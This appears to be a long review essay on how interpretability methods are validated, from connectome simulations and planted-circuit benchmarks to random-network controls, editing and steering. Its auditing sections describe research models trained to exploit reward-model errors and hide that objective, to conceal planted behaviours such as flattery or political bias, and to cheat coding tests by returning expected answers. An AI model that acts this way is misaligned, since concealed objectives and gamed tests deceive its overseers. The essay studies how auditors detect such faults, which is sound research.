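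The model divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and breaking down nutrients. Each process has its own mathematics and runs separately for one simulated second. The program then combines the results in a shared record of the cell's state before simulating the next second. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* lists 16 groups of variables in this record, including the number of copies of each protein and the positions of proteins on the DNA.

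Karr and colleagues simulated 128 normal cells. According to *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models*, the results agreed with measurements of how long the cells take to double, what they are made of and which genes are active. This shows that the 28 separate accounts fit together well enough to produce a growing cell. It is weaker evidence for each account, because many combinations of the 1,900 parameters could give the same doubling time. Searching for the right combination is also slow, because each simulated cell takes about a day on one processor core. Trying every combination of ten values for three parameters would take about 1,000 core-days.

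The simulator of the 6502 chip needed only the wiring and the behaviour of a transistor, but Karr and colleagues had to write in what the gene products do. Their simulation can show what follows from combining these roles, and researchers have used it to explore which genes the bacterium could lose, but biologists had to work out those roles first. *From cultured to uncultured genome sequences* says models this detailed are out of reach for most microbes because the roles of many genes and the speeds of many enzymes remain unknown.

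In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome of 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. Even in this cell, they did not know the function of 149 genes, almost a third of the total.

The researchers first designed a genome mainly from existing biological knowledge, but it failed to produce a living cell. They succeeded after disrupting genes at random on a large scale to see which ones the cell needed, and after accounting for pairs of genes that could replace each other. Disrupting genes was enough to produce a working cell, but it left the roles of many essential parts unexplained. Being able to build or repair something therefore doesn't by itself show that one understands it.

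In 2022 a group at the University of Illinois simulated a close, 493-gene relative of this cell. Such a simulation can include the production of a protein whose role nobody knows, but not what the protein does.

### Predicting behaviour from a fly's wiring

Jonas and Kording thought that a complete wiring map might not explain even a chip. Fly researchers have since tested how far such a map can go in a brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly, using the connectome and very little else. Each simulated neuron follows the same rule:

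20 ms × (rate of change of v) = g − (v − v₀),

where v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts and g is the input from other neurons. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike then changes g in the neurons it connects to, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses. Whether the change is positive or negative depends on the chemical that the first neuron releases, which software predicts from microscope images. The researchers took the other physical constants from earlier work and adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse.

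When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that raises the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, also became active. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. The researchers then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies and compared the results with the simulation. Of the 11 types that the simulation predicted would raise the proboscis, 10 did. Another 4 types also raised it, which the simulation did not predict.

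The researchers could check 164 predictions, and 91% were right. That figure is inflated because most of the 106 types have no effect on the proboscis, so always guessing "no effect" would have been right for 87% of them. Excluding all 106 types, the accuracy was 84%.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. In the simulation, a little-understood group of taste neurons that biologists had thought attracted flies instead suppressed feeding, though not when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments confirmed both results. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The simulation correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, whereas someone looking only at direct connections would have expected both groups to do so.

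The simulation's failures suggest what the map leaves out. Every simulated neuron is silent until something activates it, so an inhibitory neuron has no activity to suppress when it is switched on. This probably explains why the simulation missed a neuron that seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The simulation also omits electrical connections between cells and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. In another neuron that the simulation had predicted badly, Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene needed for this slower signalling. The flies then behaved as if the neuron had been silent.

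### Adding the task to the map

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. This left 734 values unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. They set these values by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

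The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and concentrated on the ten that performed best. The typical prediction of these ten was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for light or dark was already known. The network also identified the cells known to respond to motion in particular directions. With random numbers in place of the trained ones, the wiring map was still nearly enough to predict preferences for light or dark, but it predicted preferences for direction poorly.

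The map and the task together did not determine the mechanism. One type of cell detects upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 networks this cell type also preferred upward motion, in others it preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The upward group did best on the task, but its average error was less than half a percent lower than the downward group's. Recording from a single type of cell would be enough to tell these two groups apart.

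Lappalainen and colleagues also tried their approach on artificial networks whose inner activity they knew. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, kept only the list of which units were connected, and trained new networks with the same connections. When the originals had 10% of all possible connections, the activity of matching units had a typical correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. When they also kept rough estimates of connection strength, it stayed above 0.9. So a wiring map is more useful for predicting activity when connections are few or when it includes their strengths.

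### From the brain to a moving body

Researchers have now connected these models to simulated bodies, but a lifelike result can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) used a worm's connectome to control a simulated fly. They trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the walking could not be evidence that the model had captured how either animal moves.

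In the preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord without any training, keeping every setting at the value Shiu and colleagues had published. They first chose 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew and wrote down what would count as success before running each test, and seven of the pathways passed.

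Several of the others came close and showed what was missing. For instance, a large neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump failed to activate the jump's motor neuron, because the map does not record the electrical connection the two also have in real flies. When the researchers added one by hand, the signal got through. A single odour activated 68% of the cells in a region where 5 to 10% respond in a living fly, and the researchers had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength to bring the activity close to normal.

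In the body, the simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources. A version with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners reached only 18%. This is a much better control than the worm-driven fly had, and it shows that the navigation depends on the fly's actual wiring. But the researchers wrote the rules that turn motor neuron activity into steps. Under those rules, stronger activity on one side turned the simulated fly away from that side, while activating the same steering neurons on one side of a real fly turns it towards that side.

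## Interpretability methods tested on networks with a known answer

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study neural networks can know the right answer in advance, because they can build the network themselves. Some plant a mechanism in a network and check whether a method recovers it, much as Jonas and Kording recommended doing with the chip. Others run a null control, in which they apply the method to a network that has learned nothing and check whether the method still produces a finding.

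### Compiling a program into a network

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. One kind of operation changes the value at each position in the text separately, and another gathers values from other positions.

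One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it first marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists every value each one could produce. It then translates each operation into a network component, using a library of hand-designed parts. An operation on single positions becomes a feed-forward layer, which processes each position on its own, and an operation that gathers values becomes an attention head. Tracr then assigns the components to layers so that each result is computed before another component uses it. It gives every variable its own place in the vector that the layers pass along, and finally writes out the weights.

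The compiled network for counting x's uses vectors of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. A feed-forward layer calculates the mark and an attention head does the averaging. Two other layers do nothing and are there only because the design requires both kinds of layer in a fixed order.

Researchers therefore understand this network's mechanism fully from the start. But it is easier to read than a trained network, because most of its weights and activations are zero and its variables never overlap. Lindner and colleagues made some compiled networks harder to read by training them to compress their variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition, as overlapping patterns.

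### Training a network around a known circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks that had a known circuit but otherwise looked as if training had produced them. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new network. The network also had spare attention heads with no assigned step, which a method could wrongly identify as part of the circuit.

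During training, Gupta and colleagues repeatedly ran the program on one input but replaced one intermediate value with the value from another input. For example, the program for counting x's could run on "xacx" with the marks from "aaxa", which changed the fractions to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. They made the matching swap in the network and adjusted its weights if its answer differed from the program's. This trains each assigned component to do its step, but the spare components can still contribute to the answer. They therefore swapped the activity of spare components too, and adjusted the weights whenever that changed the answer. They also trained the network to answer correctly without any swaps.

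They produced 86 networks and studied 16 closely, along with one that does a simplified version of the "Mary and John" task. Replacing the activity of a component outside the circuit with its activity on another input almost never changed the output. But in one network, setting an outside component to zero changed the answer a median of 75% of the time. An outside component may supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on. A swap leaves this constant in place, but setting the component to zero removes it. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, although many researchers already consider setting activity to zero an unreliable test.

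They then compared methods for discovering circuits, including ACDC and subnetwork probing. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes every connection whose loss makes little difference. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off without spoiling the answer. Other researchers had found no clear difference between the two on circuits that people had worked out by hand. On the 16 networks with known circuits, ACDC was better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

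Circuits that researchers identified by hand are a poor substitute for a known answer. Gupta and colleagues checked the best-known one, the circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They found that some attention heads outside the circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Intervening on one feed-forward layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the circuit leaves that layer out because the original researchers did not study it.

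### How well methods find a planted circuit

For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another network with a known circuit for the same task. Each method they tested gave every connection an importance score. They then calculated the probability that a connection in the true circuit scored higher than one outside it. This is the measure that made the standard methods look better than they were on the chip. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.5.

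For ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit, they measured faithfulness instead:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing)),

where m is how strongly the network prefers the right answer. If the whole network's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and a network with every component replaced has 0, then f = 0.75. They measured f for circuits of many sizes and averaged its distance from 1, so lower is better.

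| Method | Finding the planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, swapped activity | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| The same with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
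| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Attribution patching uses a network's gradients, which measure how a small change in activity would change the output, to estimate the effect of patching each connection. It makes these estimates for all connections at once. Integrated gradients improve the estimates by taking several steps. The versions in the table that use integrated gradients swap in activity from another input.

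The best method's score of 0.81 is well above guessing but far from perfect on a small network built to contain a single circuit. Surprisingly, the most exact method did worst. It measures each connection's effect directly by patching the connections one at a time, but it ranked true connections below false ones more than half the time. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, or that the effects of single connections do not predict what happens when many change together. Experiments that lesion one part at a time also have the second problem.

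On GPT-2 the same method found circuits that matched the network's behaviour almost perfectly. By contrast, attribution patching with average activity scored well on the planted circuit and poorly on GPT-2. The two columns come from different networks, and the behavioural test swaps activity, which favours methods that do the same. Even so, a circuit's ability to reproduce behaviour is weak evidence that a method has picked the right connections.

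*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) later reported on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. None of the best entries it listed had a score on the planted circuit. On GPT-2, these entries scored 0.02 or 0.03 for distance, the same as the best older methods, so there was little room for improvement.

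They made clearer progress on a second measure, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. Combining several methods raised the GPT-2 score from 2.30 to 2.43. Scores above 1 are possible because a circuit can favor the right answer more strongly than the whole network does. A circuit that outperforms the network isn't an accurate account of it, though it could be useful to someone who wants a better network.

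### Easier or stranger than a trained network

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small, simple networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. Jonas and Kording made the same argument about the chip. The argument is convincing when a method fails for a reason that also applies to large models, such as treating each connection separately when several can replace one another.

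Some failures may come from how the researchers built the networks. Gupta and colleagues found that their training left very small gradients, which they think may explain why plain attribution patching did poorly. Attribution patching was among the better methods on the network that Mueller and colleagues trained. A method's rank can therefore depend on which planted circuit researchers use, so a result on one network is not enough to choose a tool for a real model.

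Some evidence suggests that these networks are realistic. Their weight distributions are much closer than Tracr's to those of ordinarily trained networks. They also lose accuracy in a similar way to ordinary networks when researchers remove the parts that ACDC rejects. But each performs only one task, while a language model uses the same components for many. A method that succeeds on these networks might therefore fail on a model whose circuits overlap.

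As on the chip, a perfect list of connections would not explain what any component does. Tracr's networks would allow a harder test, because researchers know which operation each component performs.

### Looking for a chosen concept

Mueller and colleagues tested the role of components more directly by looking for concepts they had specified in advance. One was the carry in addition, which the lever handles in the cash register. They gave a language model 17 + 25 and replaced the activity thought to represent the carry with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If that activity does represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

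They tried this on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, small language models from Google and Meta. The best method overall, distributed alignment search, is trained to find directions in a model's activity that have the predicted effect when replaced. Averaged over the layers, replacing these directions produced the predicted answer 31% of the time in Gemma-2, no better than chance, and 54% in Llama-3.1.

Mueller and colleagues point out that these models may not have a carry at all. The network that learned modular addition with waves shows this is a real possibility. We can't tell from the failure whether the method missed the carry or there was none to find. Testing the methods on a network with a planted carry would show which ones can find it.

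The same experiments tested sparse autoencoders. The researchers used the same procedure to choose the activity that best matched a concept, whether from a model's own units or from the features of an autoencoder trained on that model. If autoencoders separate concepts that single units mix, their features should do better than the units.

| Concept, in Gemma-2 | Model's own units | Autoencoder features |
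|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 66% | 64% |
| A city's country | 53% | 49% |
| A city's language | 54% | 53% |
| Position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question | 63% | 51% |

The figures are the share of replacements that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. The autoencoder features were no better than units for any of these concepts. This is stronger evidence than the failure to find a carry, because the same procedure found at least as much when applied to units. But it does not test whether autoencoders can recover planted features, since nobody knows how Gemma-2 represents a continent. Gupta and colleagues left autoencoders out of their comparison because their networks have too few features for a meaningful result.

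In the 2025 competition, one team improved on distributed alignment search by letting the method transform activity in more complicated ways. In Llama-3.1, the simpler version of the team's method raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70%, while the score for the carry went from 54% to 53%. Arad and colleagues warn that methods this flexible may be able to find almost any concept, including ones the model does not contain. Testing for this requires a network known to lack the concept.

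### The dead salmon

Neuroscience has a famous example of a method producing false positives. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Functional MRI tracks changes linked to blood flow in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon whose signals were significantly related to the photographs.

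The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of tests. Suppose an analysis tests 10,000 voxels and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. It should flag about 500 voxels even if none of them responds to anything. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a voxel counts only if its result would occur by chance less than once in 200,000 tests.

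*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration on BERT, an early Google language model, with every weight replaced by a random number. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for patterns of activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found several correlations that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They also trained a probe on the activity, and it classified the reviews better than chance.

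A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but the probe is a harder problem. Random weights scramble the words of a review but do not erase them, so "terrible" and "wonderful" still produce different activity. A probe can learn to detect that difference even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

For this reason, the researchers recommend comparing a trained network with a randomised copy as well as with chance. In a hypothetical case where chance is 50% and a probe scores 80% on the trained network and 70% on the random one, training could account for only 10 of the 30 points above chance. When the researchers applied this comparison to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only part of a network, or use a copy from early in training, to find out where the information came from.

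These controls would have been useful for the chip's tuning curves, but a chip with its transistors wired at random would not run. A network with random weights still turns every input into an output, which makes it an unusually convenient control, though not an inert one like the dead salmon.

### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made several randomised versions of each. In one they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread as the originals. In another they kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training.

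As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every word, so the same word never produced the same input twice. They expected this version's features to be impossible to explain.

They trained autoencoders on the activity in each version, using 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A separate language model wrote an explanation of when each feature was active. The researchers then marked tokens in new passages and had the language model judge, from the explanation alone, whether the marks were in the right places. A good score means the explanation predicts when the feature is active.

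In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version given noise instead of words scored close to chance. Among the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues also found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. The scores therefore seem to become less informative as models grow, which is a problem because researchers most want to use autoencoders on large models.

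The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds to a single token has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it stayed low, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. "Active on the word 'bank'" is an accurate explanation and easy to check, but it says nothing about what a model has learned.

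One defence of autoencoders is that they may have described the random networks correctly. Such networks still do something to their input, such as preserving patterns already in the text, and Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder could be faithfully recovering this. They first called their paper "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". They later retitled it to fault the scores, which is closer to what the experiment supports.

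Chess also provides contrary evidence. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a network trained on chess games than from a random one. Researchers know where every piece stands, so they can check features against the board instead of relying on a written explanation. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be different, because a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, while useful concepts in chess need not be rare. Either way, a high explanation score alone is not evidence that a feature came from training.

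### Several explanations for one network

Even if a trained network passes all these controls, more than one explanation may fit it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Both approaches gave more than one answer in every case. Different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and one circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms passed causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

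The function exclusive-or, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, shows how this can happen. The following networks are illustrations and do not come from the study. Each has two hidden units, p and q, and f turns negative numbers into zero. The first network counts the inputs and cancels the result if both are on:

p = f(a + b), q = f(a + b − 1), output = p − 2q.

The second has one unit for "a without b" and another for "b without a":

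p = f(a − b), q = f(b − a), output = p + q.

Both give the right output for all four possible inputs, so no test of behaviour can separate them. Disabling one hidden unit does:

| a, b | Both networks intact | Counting, p off | Counting, q off | Comparing, p off | Comparing, q off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

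An investigator who doesn't know which network she has can switch both inputs on and disable either unit. The output will change if the network counts and stay at 0 if it compares. She can find this test only by writing down both accounts and looking for an input for which they predict different outputs.

Suppose a larger network contains all four units and outputs the average of the two results, with anything above 0.25 counting as a 1. Of the 16 ways to keep or remove the units, six still give the right answer for every input. The two smallest are the counting pair and the comparing pair. A researcher who found either pair could show that it does the whole task alone and conclude that she had found the circuit.

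Single lesions would also mislead her. Every answer stays correct when she removes any single unit other than the counting unit that detects when both inputs are on. She might conclude that this unit is essential, even though the comparing pair works perfectly without it. To see that both pairs contribute, she would have to remove a whole pair and look at the raw output, which falls from 1 to 0.5 when one input is on.

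"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" calls this overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the same behaviour. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where the data are too limited to choose between explanations, as when the investigator had only the outputs of the exclusive-or networks. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing only certain kinds of explanation, such as the smallest, but this would not have helped with the four-unit network, where they need more targeted interventions.

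A method can find more than one explanation and still be working correctly. The four-unit network contains two mechanisms, so reporting only one would be a mistake. More worryingly, "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" reports that Méloux and colleagues also found many incompatible explanations for random networks. If a search is wide enough to find an explanation in a random network, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence by itself.

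### Whether the same features come back

Researchers can check for this ambiguity without knowing the right answer by training several autoencoders on the same network. If each one finds different features, no single set is the list of the network's parts. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that individual features may be unstable from one autoencoder to another, while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

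A subspace is the set of patterns that a group of features can produce together, and different groups of features can produce the same set. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4. One autoencoder might have a feature for each unit and represent this activity exactly as 3 of the first and 4 of the second. Another might have a feature that points along (0.6, 0.8) and represent the same activity, also exactly, as 5 of that feature alone, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. If a researcher named that feature and made claims about it, someone who trained the first autoencoder might never find it.

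Claims about a subspace are therefore safer than claims about one feature, but less specific. Hu and colleagues report a similar pattern for circuits, whose algorithms stayed relatively consistent across training and model size even when different components carried them out. A feature that recurs may still not matter to the network. An autoencoder trained repeatedly on a random network might find a feature for the word "bank" every time, because the word is in the text.

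## Interpretability methods tested by finding and repairing faults

Lazebnik asked whether biologists could fix a radio. For a language model, this means asking both whether looking inside helps researchers diagnose a fault and whether it helps them repair it. Either can succeed without the other. Researchers may diagnose a fault by examining a model's activity and then remove it by ordinary retraining, or they may retrain a model successfully without learning what caused the fault.

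### A model with a hidden objective

To test diagnosis, researchers need a model with a known fault, so they usually plant one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The fault involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training and sometimes score them wrongly. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing such errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, so the researchers described it as having an objective and not just a set of habits. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

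Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages to the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data.

This is weaker evidence for looking inside the model than it may seem. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two mattered. The training data also included documents that described the errors, and a team that found those documents could read about the errors there. An autoencoder might suggest what to search for, but it would then be helping the team search the data more than explaining the model. With only four teams, skill and luck could also account for the result.

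### Fifty-six planted faults

People cannot play an auditing game again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI agent, which let the team repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. For example, one copy always flattered the user, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

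They planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, this produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat normally with a model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

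| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The tools that need this access helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same milder training, and they lowered success by about 3.5 points on models given the stronger training.

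Much of the success of these tools may come from recovering training data through the model's output rather than from questioning the model. Asking a model to continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because the model reproduced something like those documents. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had it write the user's messages, it often produced users who claimed to work there, which suggested what its training conversations had contained.

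Internal methods sometimes found what conversation missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 when a helper wrote prompts for plain text, so the autoencoder was useful but not necessary.

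A relevant feature was not always enough for the agent to identify a model's fault. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found a feature for the format of programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. The feature indicated only the topic, so the agent still had to work out how the model behaved when given such problems.

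Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. Running the tool on a model with no planted behaviour would show how often it produces such false reports.

The comparison does not show how much information a model's internals contain. Without a helper to write varied prompts, the three best tools scored about the same as ordinary conversation, so part of their advantage came from those prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the other tools. But narrow training of this kind leaves traces that interpretability methods can read easily, and a fault that arose gradually might be harder to detect.

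In this benchmark, finding the fault also means naming a behaviour. An agent can correctly report flattery without identifying which components produce it or how. Even a perfect score would show only that the agent can recognise symptoms, as a driver can notice that a car pulls to the left without knowing why.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Repair seems to require more precise knowledge. If researchers know where a model stores a false or outdated fact, they should be able to correct it there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. A researcher first runs a model on a sentence such as "The Colosseum is in the city of" and saves its activity. She then runs it again with random noise added to the word "Colosseum", so that it no longer answers "Rome". Finally, she restores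 the saved activity one place at a time to see where this brings back the answer "Rome".

The strongest effects were often in feed-forward layers near the middle of the network. Meng and colleagues replaced one fact with another by changing the weights of one such layer. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the original fact.

Hase and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. The researchers found almost no such relationship, and editing layers far from the ones tracing identified could still change the fact. They also tried several other versions of the editing task. Tracing results were related to editing success in one of them, but even there, the choice of layer predicted success far better.

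Tracing results can still be correct. They show that restoring activity in one place is enough to bring back an answer, but an editor needs to know which change of weights will produce a new answer. A later layer in a network can override what an earlier one supplies, just as the engineer with the radio made up for a drifted capacitor by adjusting the coil.

Later work suggests that localisation is a better guide to editing when it identifies what a component does, not only that it affects the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that choose components by their effect on the output with a method that finds the components that look up facts. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question, and the old information was harder to recover by retraining the model.

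Checking the answer to only one question is also a weak test of an edit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which edited models went back to the old fact when someone rephrased the question. If an edit has changed the model's representation of a fact, related answers should change too.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, ran a similar test, but they changed a model's activity for a single run instead of editing its weights. They showed a national flag to Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images and text. They then replaced the part of its activity that represented the country with the corresponding activity for another country's flag, and asked it seven questions about the country.

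In one case they replaced the model's activity for Ireland with its activity for Tunisia. The capital changed from Dublin to Tunis and the currency code from EUR to TND, but the internet domain and telephone code did not become Tunisia's. Across 51 pairs of countries, replacing more of the activity changed most answers correctly, though telephone codes remained unreliable. This suggests that the model uses the same information about a country for several tasks, but that account does not explain the exceptions.

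### Steering compared with simpler methods

Steering offers a way to change behaviour without editing any weights. Researchers record activity h on texts that show a property, such as politeness, and on texts that do not. They then subtract one average from the other:

v = average h with the property − average h without it.

While the model runs, researchers replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets the strength of the change. They can take v from a feature in a sparse autoencoder, for example.

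The obvious alternative is to ask the model in a prompt for what one wants. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with internal methods on Google's Gemma-2 models, across a large set of concepts. Prompting steered the models better than every internal method, and fine-tuning came second. For detecting a concept in a text, the simple difference of averages was among the best methods. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or detection.

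Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, some on sparse autoencoder features and some on the model's ordinary activity. The probes trained on ordinary activity did better, especially on types of request absent from their training data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

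The poor steering results may be partly due to how researchers chose features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that bring it into the output. Few features did both well. When the researchers kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. A label based on when a feature is active, like a neuron's tuning curve, describes what the feature responds to but doesn't establish what it causes.

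Some later results are more favourable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, examined models that behave badly in many situations after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. The researchers compared autoencoder features before and after this training and found one linked to toxic characters. Increasing its activity made a normal model behave badly, and reducing it improved a faulty one. Training the faulty model on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, and this repair did not require the feature.

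Steering has also been useful as part of a training method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop repairs for ten kinds of fault. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The winning method steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the original to imitate the copy. It closed 26.4% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. When the researchers ruled out steering but still allowed imitation of an unsteered copy, the best result was 18.7%.

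Steering probably accounts for some of this difference, but the restricted agents also lacked several other techniques, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

Successful steering does not identify a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues argue that it shows researchers have found a way to control the output. The direction v may mix several concepts, and another direction might work equally well. To show that the model itself uses v to represent honesty, researchers would need further evidence, such as the same effect on very different texts and predictable results when they combine v with other changes. Prompting does not identify a mechanism either, so its success in AxBench shows only that it is a better tool for control.

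### Why removal and restoration can disagree

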